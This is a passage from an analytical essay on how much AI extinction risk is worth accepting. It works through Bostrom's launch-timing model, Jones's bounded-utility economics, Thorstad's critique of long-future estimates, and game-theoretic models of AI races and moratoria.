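A critic on the forum LessWrong, where Bostrom also posted the paper, complained that assuming a life expectancy of a million or a billion years instead of 1,400 would have favored immediate launch in nearly every case. Bostrom replied that he had picked 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily, and that immediate launch isn't always the best choice in his fuller models, even for billion-year lives.

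For a very large prize, the cutoff is the yearly loss from waiting divided by the sum of that loss and the rate at which the risk falls. Here that is 5.5 ÷ (5.5 + 10.5), or 34%. (A 10% fall over a year is a continuous rate of about 10.5%.) Binder's model has the same form. Without discounting, Bostrom's yearly loss is the 2.5% of people who die, which gives a cutoff of about 19%. Binder's yearly loss is the 0.1% chance that humanity dies out, which gives a cutoff of just under 1%. The impersonal view favors a longer wait because humanity can survive a delay during which many people die.

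### What a year of delay costs the living

Bostrom's figure of 2.5% is too high for a short delay. It is based on people having the same chance of dying every year, but most people alive today will die decades from now. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's eight billion people.

In the model that counts only years of life, using 0.8% instead of 2.5% means that immediate launch is best only if the risk is below about 6%, down from 19%. If the risk starts at 20%, the best delay grows from eight months to roughly a decade. With discounting and a doubled quality of life, the cutoff falls from 25% to 16%.

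A rougher calculation leads to the same conclusion. One percentage point of extinction risk means 80 million expected deaths, about as many people as now die worldwide in 15 months. Even if superintelligence ended death on the day it arrived, a one-year delay that lowered the risk by more than about 0.8 points would, on balance, save lives among people now alive. On the impersonal view, a one-point reduction would justify a delay of 10 million years.

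However, averaging across people hides conflicts between their interests. Someone with terminal cancer is much less likely than a healthy 20-year-old to survive a ten-year delay. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the best delay. Medical progress would lengthen it. In one scenario with a 50% risk, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years if death rates fall before the launch to the level he expects afterwards. When critics on LessWrong proposed research on longevity or on preserving the dead for later revival, Bostrom agreed that progress on either would be a good way to reduce the harm of waiting.

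### What else people care about

Most people want more than a long and pleasant life. Häggström imagines asking ordinary people what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000. He expects them to find the question crazy rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. Jan Kulveit, another critic, mentions that people want happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end and that they can understand.

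The 2026 paper does discuss concern for relatives. Grandparents may prefer a delay for their grandchildren's sake, and grandchildren may prefer speed for their grandparents' sake, so Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel. But this covers only relatives who are already alive. The paper gives no weight to a person's wish for humanity to continue after their own death.

Giving future generations a little weight changes the answer a great deal. One LessWrong commenter reran the simplest timing model, assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the delay grew from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, while the risk at launch fell from about 19% to 6%.

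How much people care about the distant future is harder to establish. As evidence that they do, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, pointed to climate policy and plans for storing nuclear waste for centuries. As evidence that they don't, other commenters cited falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked a plain question about human extinction didn't rate it as uniquely bad. Bostrom argued that governments come closer to serving existing citizens than to treating all possible future people equally. Habryka agreed that governments don't treat everyone equally, but said this is very different from not minding whether humanity dies out. He is right that these differ, and the 11-year result suggests that even a modest concern for posterity matters.

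Habryka also objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked everything on a slim chance of immortality. That does follow if the choice is between taking the gamble now and never taking it, because a 3% chance of living 1,400 years gives 42 expected years, slightly more than 40 years for certain.

Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom lets x stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A policy certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years scores the same as a 3% chance that everyone survives. Most people would consider the policy monstrous, yet it at least leaves survivors who could have descendants. Bostrom replied that he never meant to call a 97% risk "acceptable". The model shows only that life expectancy would rise, given its assumptions. That is a fair defense of the arithmetic, but it means the 97% figure alone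 cannot justify a launch.

The assumptions also leave out some bad outcomes. One is that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires get 1,400 years of life, which would raise average life expectancy by less than five hours. Some critics also fear outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI. If catastrophe were as bad as 1,400 good years are good, the cutoff would fall from 97% to 49%.

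Even if a launch were a good bet for everyone, it might wrong them. Häggström wants at least a solid majority of the world's people to agree first, and criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Kulveit similarly points out that in the surgery analogy, patients decide for themselves whether to have the operation. Bostrom replied that patients still need to know the risks and benefits, and that analyzing the choice doesn't settle who should make it.

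Häggström also suspects that the paper's restriction to existing people works as a "deniability clause", which would let Bostrom disown the reckless policies that readers take from it. Bostrom told his critics on LessWrong that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it might be part of a more plausible view. He had planned to study the best timing on the impersonal view as well, but left that for future work "which might never get done". The 2026 paper therefore gives no reason to reject the 2003 argument for caution.

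### How long will the future last?

Valuing one percentage point of risk at 10 million years assumes that humanity will last a billion years if it survives the present danger. The philosopher David Thorstad challenges such estimates in *High Risk, Low Reward*. According to a *Summary* of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a high risk of extinction makes lowering the risk look urgent, but if the risk continues, it also makes humanity less likely to survive into later centuries.

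In the simplest version of the argument, every century is equally valuable and humanity faces the same risk in each century after this one. If that risk is 20%, a civilization that survives this century will last five more on average. Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point therefore gains 1% of 500 years, or five years. The table shows how this gain changes with the risk in later centuries.

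| Risk in each later century | Expected length of the future | Value of a one-point cut now |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 500 years | 5 years |
| 1% | 10,000 years | 100 years |
| 0.01% | 1 million years | 10,000 years |
| 0.00001% | 1 billion years | 10 million years |

Bostrom's 2003 figure holds only if the later risk is no more than one in ten million per century. Steady improvement in people's lives doesn't make up for a higher risk. Suppose the later risk is 20% per century, and the second century is twice as good as the first, the third three times as good, and so on. Cutting near-term risk by one percentage point would still be worth only 25 years at today's standard.

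People who believe in an astronomically valuable future usually reply that humanity is in a "time of perils", a short dangerous period that will give way to a much safer one. Thorstad's argument allows for this, and if it were true, lowering the risk would be overwhelmingly valuable. But the risk would have to fall very far and stay low for a very long time. An aligned superintelligence might achieve that by preventing wars and pandemics, but this is speculative because nobody has built one.

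A time of perils can also be a reason to hurry. Bostrom cites a 2020 paper in which Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that faster economic growth could shorten the dangerous period, because richer societies can spend more on safety. This argument is more convincing for risks that continue year after year, such as nuclear war, than for a risk that comes mainly from the launch of a new technology, since launching it sooner leaves less time to make it safe.

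If Thorstad is right and the danger never passes, a one-in-a-billion cut in risk no longer justifies a year's delay, but larger cuts still do. If other threats carry a 20% risk per century both before and after AI arrives, life after AI would be far better than life now, and safety improves by 10% a year, it's best to wait until the risk from AI has fallen to about 2%, compared with just under 1% in the earlier example. Five centuries with eight billion people would also contain about 12 times as many years of life as people now alive have left. Extinction would still kill everyone now alive, so even someone who ignores future generations has a reason to accept a year's delay that cuts the risk by a full percentage point.

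## How much extinction risk does bounded utility accept?

In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Aaronson, who was working on safety at OpenAI at the time, put his own at up to 0.02. This is a cutoff for acceptable risk, separate from any estimate of how large the risk is. In a follow-up, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he gave a probability of around 2% that the race to build generative AI will play a central part in human extinction, and a similar or higher probability that it will play a central part in saving humanity.

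Aaronson's cutoff is a personal judgment, but economists can calculate cutoffs from a utility function. The results depend heavily on whether the function is bounded above.

### Trading survival for growth

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses a family of utility functions that economists often apply to saving and insurance. (Charles Jones is an economist at Stanford, and the *American Economic Review: Insights* published the paper in 2024.) If c is a person's yearly consumption, as a multiple of today's US average, the utility of a year of life is

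u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) ÷ (1 − γ)

or ū + log c when γ is exactly 1. The number γ, called relative risk aversion, controls how quickly extra money loses its value. When consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls to a half if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2 and an eighth if γ is 3. The constant ū sets how good it is to be alive, on a scale where death is 0.

When γ is 2, the formula becomes ū − 1/c. As consumption grows, 1/c shrinks towards zero, so utility approaches ū but never reaches it. Utility has a ceiling like this whenever γ is above 1. If γ is 1 or below, utility grows without limit, though it may grow slowly, as log c does.

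Jones calculates ū from the value that Americans place on their lives, about $250,000 per year of life, or six times average consumption. This makes ū equal to 7 if γ is 2 and 6.5 if γ is 3. Today's utility is 6 in both cases, so the average American already has 86% or 92% of the maximum utility that money could provide.

In Jones's simplest model, society can run a powerful AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Another year is worthwhile as long as

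δ × v(c) < g

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. That value starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. Society should stop when v(c) reaches g ÷ δ, which is 10.

| γ | Years of use | Final consumption | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
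| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

With log utility, v(c) rises by 4 only when log c rises by 4, which takes a 55-fold increase in consumption and 40 years of growth. The chance of surviving all 40 years is about 67%. With γ at 2, a 57% increase in consumption raises v(c) by the same amount.

Even with unbounded utility, society should never switch the AI on if the yearly risk is 2%, because g ÷ δ is then 5, which is below 6. This holds for all three values of γ. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration, and nobody knows the real risk well enough to tell 1% from 2%.

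The 33% also depends on the assumption that growth ends permanently when the AI is stopped. Suppose instead that ordinary growth of 2% a year continues, and that people discount the future by 2% a year. The AI then adds only 8 percentage points to annual growth, and extinction also destroys the ordinary growth still to come. Someone with log utility should then stop the AI after 10 years, accepting a total extinction risk of just under 10%.

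The acceptable risk also depends on income. With γ at 2, the average American should accept a yearly risk of up to 1.7% for 10% growth. Someone who consumes half as much should accept up to 4%, and someone who consumes twice as much only 0.8%. But the utility function is unreliable for very poor people. It gives life a negative value when consumption is below a seventh of the US average, or about $5,700 a year, and billions of people live on less than that without wishing they were dead.

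### Infinite wealth and longer lives

Jones also considers a single decision to adopt AI or do without it forever. Adopting it carries an immediate, one-time risk of extinction. If everyone survives, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately, an extreme version of what some writers call a singularity. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year.

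The cutoff is 1 minus the ratio of the future's value without AI to its value with safe AI. The table also covers the case where AI halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
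| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

If γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption has infinite utility, and any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable. This is fanaticism in an ordinary economic model, and Jones finds the result unappealing. If γ is 2, a society with ordinary growth can already expect 92.9% of the welfare that infinite consumption would bring, so it should accept at most a 7.1% risk of extinction, however rich the AI could make it.

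A person with bounded utility can still accept a good deal of extinction risk. Estimates of γ are often around 1.5, and at that value Jones's formula gives a cutoff of about 10% for fast growth and 17% for infinite consumption. For 10% growth with no medical benefits, the 5% risk that AI researchers typically estimate would be acceptable if γ is 1.5, borderline if it is 2, and too high if it is 3.

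But these cutoffs apply only if society must adopt the AI now or never. Jones notes that it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling. If each year of waiting lowers the risk by a tenth of its current level, the cutoff for adopting at once when γ is 2 drops from 4.9% to about 1.6%.

Lower mortality makes such a difference because, as Jones puts it, longer lives are "in the same units" as extinction risk. People with plenty of money still want more years to enjoy it. The model discounts future welfare by 2% a year, 1% for impatience (after allowing for births) and 1% for deaths. Halving the death rate lowers the discount to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more even to people who gain nothing from extra consumption. That justifies a risk of 1 − 1.5 ÷ 2, or 25%. Higher consumption adds the last few percentage points in the table.

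### How unbounded value returns

The ceiling applies to one year of one person's life. It doesn't limit the number of years or people, so the total can still grow forever.

Jones shows this by lowering the rate at which the model discounts future welfare. Without AI, the rate is now 0.55% a year. An AI that halves the death rate lowers it to 0.05%, which makes the future 11 times as valuable. The cutoff for infinite consumption and longer lives rises to 91.2% with γ at 2 and 91.0% with γ at 3, so the ceiling on yearly utility hardly matters any more.

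If AI doesn't reduce mortality, patience has the opposite effect. The cutoffs fall to 3.1% and 0.9% and approach zero as discounting disappears, because people are risking an endless future for a limited improvement. Someone who expects humanity to die out anyway has less reason to be patient, so *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that acknowledging extinction risk reduces the incentive to prevent it.

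In a simpler example without discounting, the same number of people are born each year, and all have equally good lives of the same length. If AI doubles the length of life, the population doubles too, and someone who adds up everyone's welfare should accept a 50% risk of extinction. A tenfold increase justifies a 90% risk, and a hundredfold increase 99%. Bostrom's 97% comes from the same kind of calculation for people now alive.

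A larger population has the same effect. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the blogger harsimony (2024) lets AI raise population growth from 1% to 2% a year and gets a cutoff of 52%, compared with 30% in Jones's version. Faster growth pushes it up to 100%. If the value of a population rises only with its logarithm, the cutoff is 36%. If that value has a ceiling, the cutoff stays at about 8% however fast the population grows.

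People who want to avoid fanaticism therefore need a ceiling on the value of the whole future, as well as on how much a person can enjoy in a year. That brings back the philosophical problems with bounded utility, such as being nearly indifferent between a very good future and a far better one.

Jones's model, like Bostrom's, treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones notes that many people think the chance of extinction is worse, which could lower their cutoffs.

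### What is a year of life worth?

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find a far lower cutoff with similar functions. They compare ordinary growth of 1.75% a year with an AI takeover that either kills everyone at once or raises growth to 30%. With a discount rate of 3% a year and a γ of 1.5, the value they consider realistic, the cutoff is 0.28%.

| γ | Growiec and Prettner's cutoff |
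|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything below 100% |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

Jones's formula gives about 10% at a γ of 1.5, for a smaller increase in growth, so the ceiling alone can't explain such a low figure. The difference comes from the value of life. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption against the minimum a person needs to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, or $17 million at the US average, compared with six years of consumption in Jones's model. People who value their lives this highly are already very close to the ceiling and have almost nothing to gain from growth.

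If Growiec and Prettner used Jones's value of life and changed nothing else, their cutoff would be about 16%. Their 0.28% is therefore weak evidence that ordinary risk aversion rules out a gamble on AI. A policymaker using either model needs to decide whether utility has a ceiling and how close people are to it.

Growiec and Prettner also find that society should accept certain extinction if it comes at least 196 years after the takeover. This follows from the same numbers as the 0.28% cutoff. At a discount rate of 3%, everything after those 196 years makes up only about 0.28% of the future's value. Anyone who cares about people born in the 23rd century will want a lower discount rate.

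They also point out that a few politicians and executives may make the decision for everyone. Their careers suggest they are unusually tolerant of risk, and competitive pressure may push them to accept more. In slides from August 2025, Jones similarly wonders whether entrepreneurs are "not very risk averse". A leader with log utility might accept a one-in-three chance of extinction that most citizens would refuse, so the acceptable risk depends on whose γ the calculation uses.

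### Paying to lower the risk

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that someone will build the AI and asks how much society should pay to make it safer. The paper begins with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. That is more than a year's GDP per person, about $85,000, even though it gives no weight to future generations.

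The optimal amount of spending also depends on how much it reduces the risk. In Jones's main example, the risk is 1% over the next ten years, and safety work can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations that Jones ran with different assumptions, optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, but it was zero in a third of them because the risk was very small or spending reduced it too little.

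These recommendations are hard to reconcile with the $10 million value of life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, but reducing extinction risk by 0.33 percentage points is worth only about $33,000 per person. The model appears to include only one year of lost consumption, although the spending lasts ten. With the full cost included, Jones's main example wouldn't justify any spending unless future generations matter or safety work is more effective than Jones assumes.

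The case for smaller budgets is much stronger. Jones suggests that $100 billion, a third of 1% of US GDP, would be easy to justify. That is about $300 for each American, so it is worth paying if it lowers the risk of extinction by 0.003 percentage points. Early safety spending may well do better than that. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent only about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, and the first projects funded in a new field are often the most useful.

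Growiec and Prettner's own estimates of what society would pay are much higher. Even with log utility, they find that people should give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. But they assume 30% growth in both the risky future and the safe one, so after a few decades, people who gave up that share would still be far richer than people are today.

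### When losses have no limit

A similar argument about losses appeared in climate economics more than a decade earlier. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2008) studies disasters that are very unlikely but whose size nobody can confidently limit. Its best-known result, the "dismal theorem", is that the expected loss from such disasters can be infinite. If it is, society should be willing to pay any amount to prevent them, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis stops working.

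The theorem relies on how the same utility functions behave at low consumption. When γ is 2, utility is ū − 1/c, which falls without limit as consumption c approaches zero. Suppose climate change has a 1% chance of halving consumption, a 0.5% chance of cutting it to a quarter, a 0.25% chance of cutting it to an eighth, and so on. Each step is half as likely as the one before but makes 1/c twice as large. Every step therefore adds about the same amount to the expected loss, and the total is infinite, as in a St. Petersburg game with losses instead of prizes.

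If each step is only a quarter as likely as the one before, the total is finite. Statisticians say that a distribution has a "fat tail" when extreme outcomes become unlikely only slowly, and the theorem needs a tail fat enough to make the total infinite as the losses grow. Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agrees that the choice of distribution is important but argues that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. One of these conditions is that the possible loss has no limit, so a floor under utility removes the infinity however fat the tail is.

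Jones's utility functions have a ceiling but no floor. They avoid the dismal theorem because extinction has a utility of zero, so the loss is only the value of the lives it ends. If AI could also leave survivors in lasting and ever deeper misery, the expected loss might again be infinite, and the cutoff for acceptable risk would fall to zero. An official who adds a ceiling to rule out reckless bets on AI, but no floor, can therefore end up with an equally fanatical case for caution.

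### Sharing the prize

Jones, Growiec and Prettner all consider a single decision-maker who chooses for humanity. In a race, a ceiling on utility also affects how much each side gains by winning everything instead of taking a share.

Let s be the share of the prize that an actor gets, from 0 to 1, and suppose that getting nothing is as bad as catastrophe. If the actor's utility is s, half the prize for certain is as good as an even chance of all of it. Suppose instead that utility is 1 − e^(−5s), which rises quickly and then levels off below 1. Half the prize for certain then has a utility of 0.92, while an even chance of all of it has an expected utility of 0.50. An actor with this function should require at least a 92% chance of winning everything before gambling a certain half, and would prefer a certain 15% of the prize to an even chance of all of it.

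This makes an agreement much easier to find. Suppose two equally matched rivals can either divide the prize or race for all of it, and the race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, leaving each with a 45% chance of winning. If a rival's utility equals its share of the prize, s, both prefer a deal only if each gets more than 45%, so they have little room to bargain. If utility is instead 1 − e^(−5s), each should accept any share above 12%.

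Leveling off also matters without an agreement, because the winner may leave the loser something. The value of a rival's safe victory, w, is the utility of what the loser gets divided by the utility of the whole prize. The table shows how much added risk of catastrophe an actor should accept to raise its chance of winning by 20 percentage points.

| Share the rival would leave | w if utility is s | Acceptable added risk | w if utility levels off | Acceptable added risk |
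|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | No limit | 0 | No limit |
| 10% | 0.10 | No limit | 0.40 | 30 points |
| 30% | 0.30 | 47 points | 0.78 | 5.6 points |
| 50% | 0.50 | 20 points | 0.92 | 1.6 points |

A bigger prize strengthens the case for sharing. If the prize becomes ten times as large and the actor's needs stay the same, the utility function becomes 1 − e^(−50s), and a sure tenth of the prize is worth 0.99 out of a maximum of 1. In a world of enormous wealth, the second-largest economy could be almost as well off as the largest. If utility has a ceiling, people who argue for racing because transformative AI will create unimaginable abundance are also giving a reason to settle for part of it.

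This works for wealth and medicine but not for power over the other side, since two countries can't both dominate each other. A government that mainly wants to dominate, or mainly fears being dominated, will see less value in half the prize. It also has to believe that its half is certain. If a rival could break the agreement and take everything, accepting half is a gamble too.

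## Does fear of catastrophe restrain rivals in a race?

How much risk an actor should accept depends partly on what its rival will do. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's 2013 model of an AI race, several teams each decide how careful to be. Care slows a team down, and the winner's precautions alone determine the chance of disaster. A team that skimps on safety is therefore more likely both to win and to cause a disaster. The risk rises when teams know more about how their rivals are doing. But in this model, a disaster is never worse for a team than a safe victory by its most hated rival. Later models allow a catastrophe of any severity, and their results seem to conflict on whether a worse one slows the race.

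### Why the size of the catastrophe can cancel out

Tan models the final stage of a race between two countries that could each deploy AGI. The leader, which deploys first, pays a cost I. With probability p the AI is safe, and the leader gets a prize worth V while the follower gets nothing. Otherwise there is a catastrophe, which costs each country D. A payoff of zero means that nobody has deployed anything. The expected payoffs are

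leader: pV − (1 − p)D − I

follower: −(1 − p)D

A country that expects its rival to deploy should go first if the leader's payoff is higher. The term (1 − p)D appears in both payoffs, so it cancels, and the condition becomes

V > I ÷ p

If the cost is 1 and the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, leading is better than following whenever the prize is worth more than 1.25. This is true whether the loss from a catastrophe is 10 or a trillion. Bounded utility makes no difference either, because a limit on the loss would apply to both countries.

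Whether deployment is better than nobody deploying is another matter. For that, the leader's payoff has to be above zero, which means

V > (I + (1 − p)D) ÷ p

| Loss from catastrophe (D) | Leading beats following if the prize is above | Deploying beats nobody deploying if the prize is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 26.25 |

Tan calls the gap between the two thresholds the "suicide region". If the prize is 3 and D is 10, the leader's expected payoff is −0.6 and the follower's is −2. Both countries would be better off if nobody deployed, but each would rather lead than follow. A worse catastrophe widens the region because it raises only the second threshold.

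The size of the loss cancels out, but its probability still matters because a developer wins no prize if its AI is unsafe. If the chance that the AI is safe falls from 80% to 50%, the threshold for going first rises from 1.25 to 2.

The result also depends on catastrophe being equally likely whichever country deploys. If it is, going first raises a country's chance of winning without adding risk, so it can be worthwhile even if the country thinks its rival's safe victory would be nearly as good as its own.

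Companies can face the same problem. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A catastrophe would hit them even if they dropped out, so, as Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." This may help explain why some AI executives ask for regulation while spending billions on the race. Rules that bind every firm would let each slow down without falling behind.

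### Why nuclear deterrence is different

During the Cold War, fear of a terrible war was supposed to keep either side from starting one. Tan explains the contrast with an AI race by what happens to a country that waits. A nuclear power that decides against a first strike can expect peace to continue, because its rival fears retaliation. The expected payoff of waiting is therefore about zero, and the expected loss from war counts only against striking.

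If p is now the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, striking is worthwhile only if the prize V exceeds (I + (1 − p)D) ÷ p, the same formula as the second threshold in the AGI race. A worse war or an enemy arsenal that is harder to destroy raises this threshold, making a first strike less attractive. With D at 100 and an 80% chance of success, the prize has to exceed 26.25. If the enemy hides its missiles in submarines and the chance of success falls to 10%, the prize has to exceed 910.

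In Tan's model, nobody can retaliate against a country that has a superintelligence under its control, and waiting doesn't protect anyone from the leader's mistakes. But the difference between the two cases also comes from Tan's assumption that if one country waits, the other deploys. If a government could expect its rival to wait too, waiting would be worth about zero in the AGI race as well, and the whole expected loss would count against deploying.

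### The "saviour premium"

Fear of catastrophe can even be a reason to hurry. Suppose a country thinks that its own AI would be safe with probability p, but that its rival's would be safe only with a lower probability r. By going first, it lowers the chance of catastrophe by p − r. This adds D × (p − r) to the value of leading, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". Leading is then better than following if

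V > (I − D × (p − r)) ÷ p

If the country gives its own AI an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's 70%, and D is 10, the premium is 1. This equals the cost of deploying, so the threshold falls to zero and any prize at all is a reason to go first. With D at 100, the threshold is about −11, so the country should go first even if winning were a burden. As D grows without limit, even the smallest believed advantage in safety is enough to justify going first. A person who fears extinction above everything else can therefore be the most eager to race.

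Tan points out that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified racing by claiming to be more responsible than their rivals. They may sincerely believe this, but they can't all be right. If two labs each have an 80% chance of building safe AI but each thinks the other's chance is 70%, both will hurry because each wrongly believes it is the safer one.

Hurrying can also erase a country's safety advantage. In Tan's model, the chance of safe AI is 1 − e^(−λt), where t is the time spent on safety research and λ is how quickly that research raises the chance. Cutting research time by a quarter lowers an 80% chance to 70%. If a country has to cut that much to overtake a less careful rival, it builds AI first, but that AI is no safer than the rival's would have been.

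### When a worse catastrophe does slow the race

Contrary to Tan, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* concludes that a moratorium on superintelligence is in states' own interest if they think a catastrophe would be bad enough. In its model, two states each choose to race or to pause. Pausing means halting for long enough to make development safe, so a state that pauses can still win. The risk of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused. A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −C.

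Take two evenly matched states in a winner-take-all race whose outcome is fairly predictable. The paper's formulas give the following chances.

| Choices | A's chance of finishing first | B's chance of finishing first | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| A races, B pauses | 82% | 18% | 12% |
| Both race | 50% | 50% | 15% |

If a state's rival pauses, the state can prevent a 12% risk of catastrophe by pausing too, which is worth the lost chance of winning if C is above 1.6. But if the rival races, pausing lowers the risk by less than three points, from 15% to 12%, and reduces the state's chance of finishing first from 50% to 18%. Pausing is then worthwhile only if C is above 8.9.

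These two cutoffs separate three of the paper's four "strategic worlds". Below 1.6, both states race ("Preemption"). Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses only if it expects the other to ("Trust"). Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does ("Safe Harmony"). The cutoffs fall if the loser gets part of the prize or if the outcome is harder to predict.

| Loser's payoff after a safe win | Predictability of the outcome | Both race if C is below | Both pause regardless if C is above |
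|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | High | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.3 | High | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 0 | Lower | 0.8 | 2.2 |

The fourth world, "Subversion", requires one state to be ahead. Suppose the leader would win 90% of the time if both states made the same choice. If C is between about 1 and 3.7, the leader pauses but the laggard races, because racing raises its chance of finishing first from 10% to 33% and the 5% risk of catastrophe isn't bad enough to deter it. If C is higher, both pause. A government with a comfortable lead therefore has good reason to be careful, but its caution is reassuring only if the laggard also fears catastrophe.

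The model probably makes restraint look more effective than it would be, because in it a pause removes all the risk. If careful development could also end in catastrophe, pausing would achieve less, and C would have to be larger to justify it. States also act on their own estimate of C, which could be far too low.

### What decides between the two results

Other models also find that a bad enough catastrophe makes restraint possible. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), two countries choose between normal development and a faster, riskier kind. Both speed up if the advantage of being first is larger than the perceived harm from the added risk. If the perceived harm is larger, cooperation becomes stable, though they may still speed up. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*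 (Root, 2026) analyzes a series of games and finds that adding the cumulative risk of catastrophe could create conditions for cooperation.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint if the other shows it too. They argue that the usual reasons for racing support seeing the race as a trust dilemma. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and states care most about survival, then a race could provoke a war between great powers or end in loss of control, so rational states should want to avoid it.

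Tan's formulas can also produce a trust dilemma. Here are one country's payoffs when the prize is 3 and D is 10, assuming each country is equally likely to be first if both try to deploy.

| | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | −2 |
| Deploy | −0.6 | −1.3 |

Tan's suicide region and the trust dilemma are the same situation, in which a country should deploy if it expects its rival to deploy and wait if it expects its rival to wait. Tan's conclusion that a country should deploy follows from assuming that the rival won't wait. Tan defends this assumption by saying that the model describes a race already under way, in which acceleration is the default, while Abraham and colleagues describe the decision whether to start one.

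If the prize is 5 instead of 3, deploying alone is worth +1 and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Raising D to 100 lowers the value of deploying alone to −17 and makes the game a trust dilemma again. The next table shows which game the countries face for different prizes.

| Kind of game | Prize if D is 10 | Prize if D is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody wants to deploy | Below 1.25 | Below 1.25 |
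| Trust dilemma | 1.25 to 3.75 | 1.25 to 26.25 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3.75 to 6.25 | 26.25 to 51.25 |
| Both gain from racing | Above 6.25 | Above 51.25 |

According to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post, the race is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of doom exceeds W ÷ (W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm from doom. The cutoff is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. One commenter noted that leaders who hope superintelligence will save them from dying of old age may value winning a great deal, which would raise their cutoff.

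The worse it would be to lose the race, the more trust restraint requires, though this border stays the same. In the example with a prize of 3 and a D of 10, a country should wait if it thinks there is more than a 54% chance that its rival will wait. If losing safely had a payoff of -5 instead of 0, that threshold would be 82%. Describing defeat as the end of freedom can therefore make an agreement harder to reach, even when both sides would keep it.

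The worse the catastrophe, the less trust the country needs in order to wait. With D at 100 and losing safely worth zero again, it should wait if it sees even a 4% chance that its rival will wait too. Its gain from beating a rival that deploys anyway is the same as before, but the harm from deploying when the rival would have waited is about 30 times larger. So Tan is right that the size of the catastrophe doesn't matter to a country that is certain its rival will deploy, but it does matter if the country has even a little doubt.

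The saviour premium also changes if the rival might wait. Suppose a government cares only about avoiding catastrophe and believes that its own AI is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's 70%. If the rival is sure to deploy, trying to go first lowers the risk. But if the government thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the rival will wait too, it should wait, because deploying would probably create more danger than it prevents.

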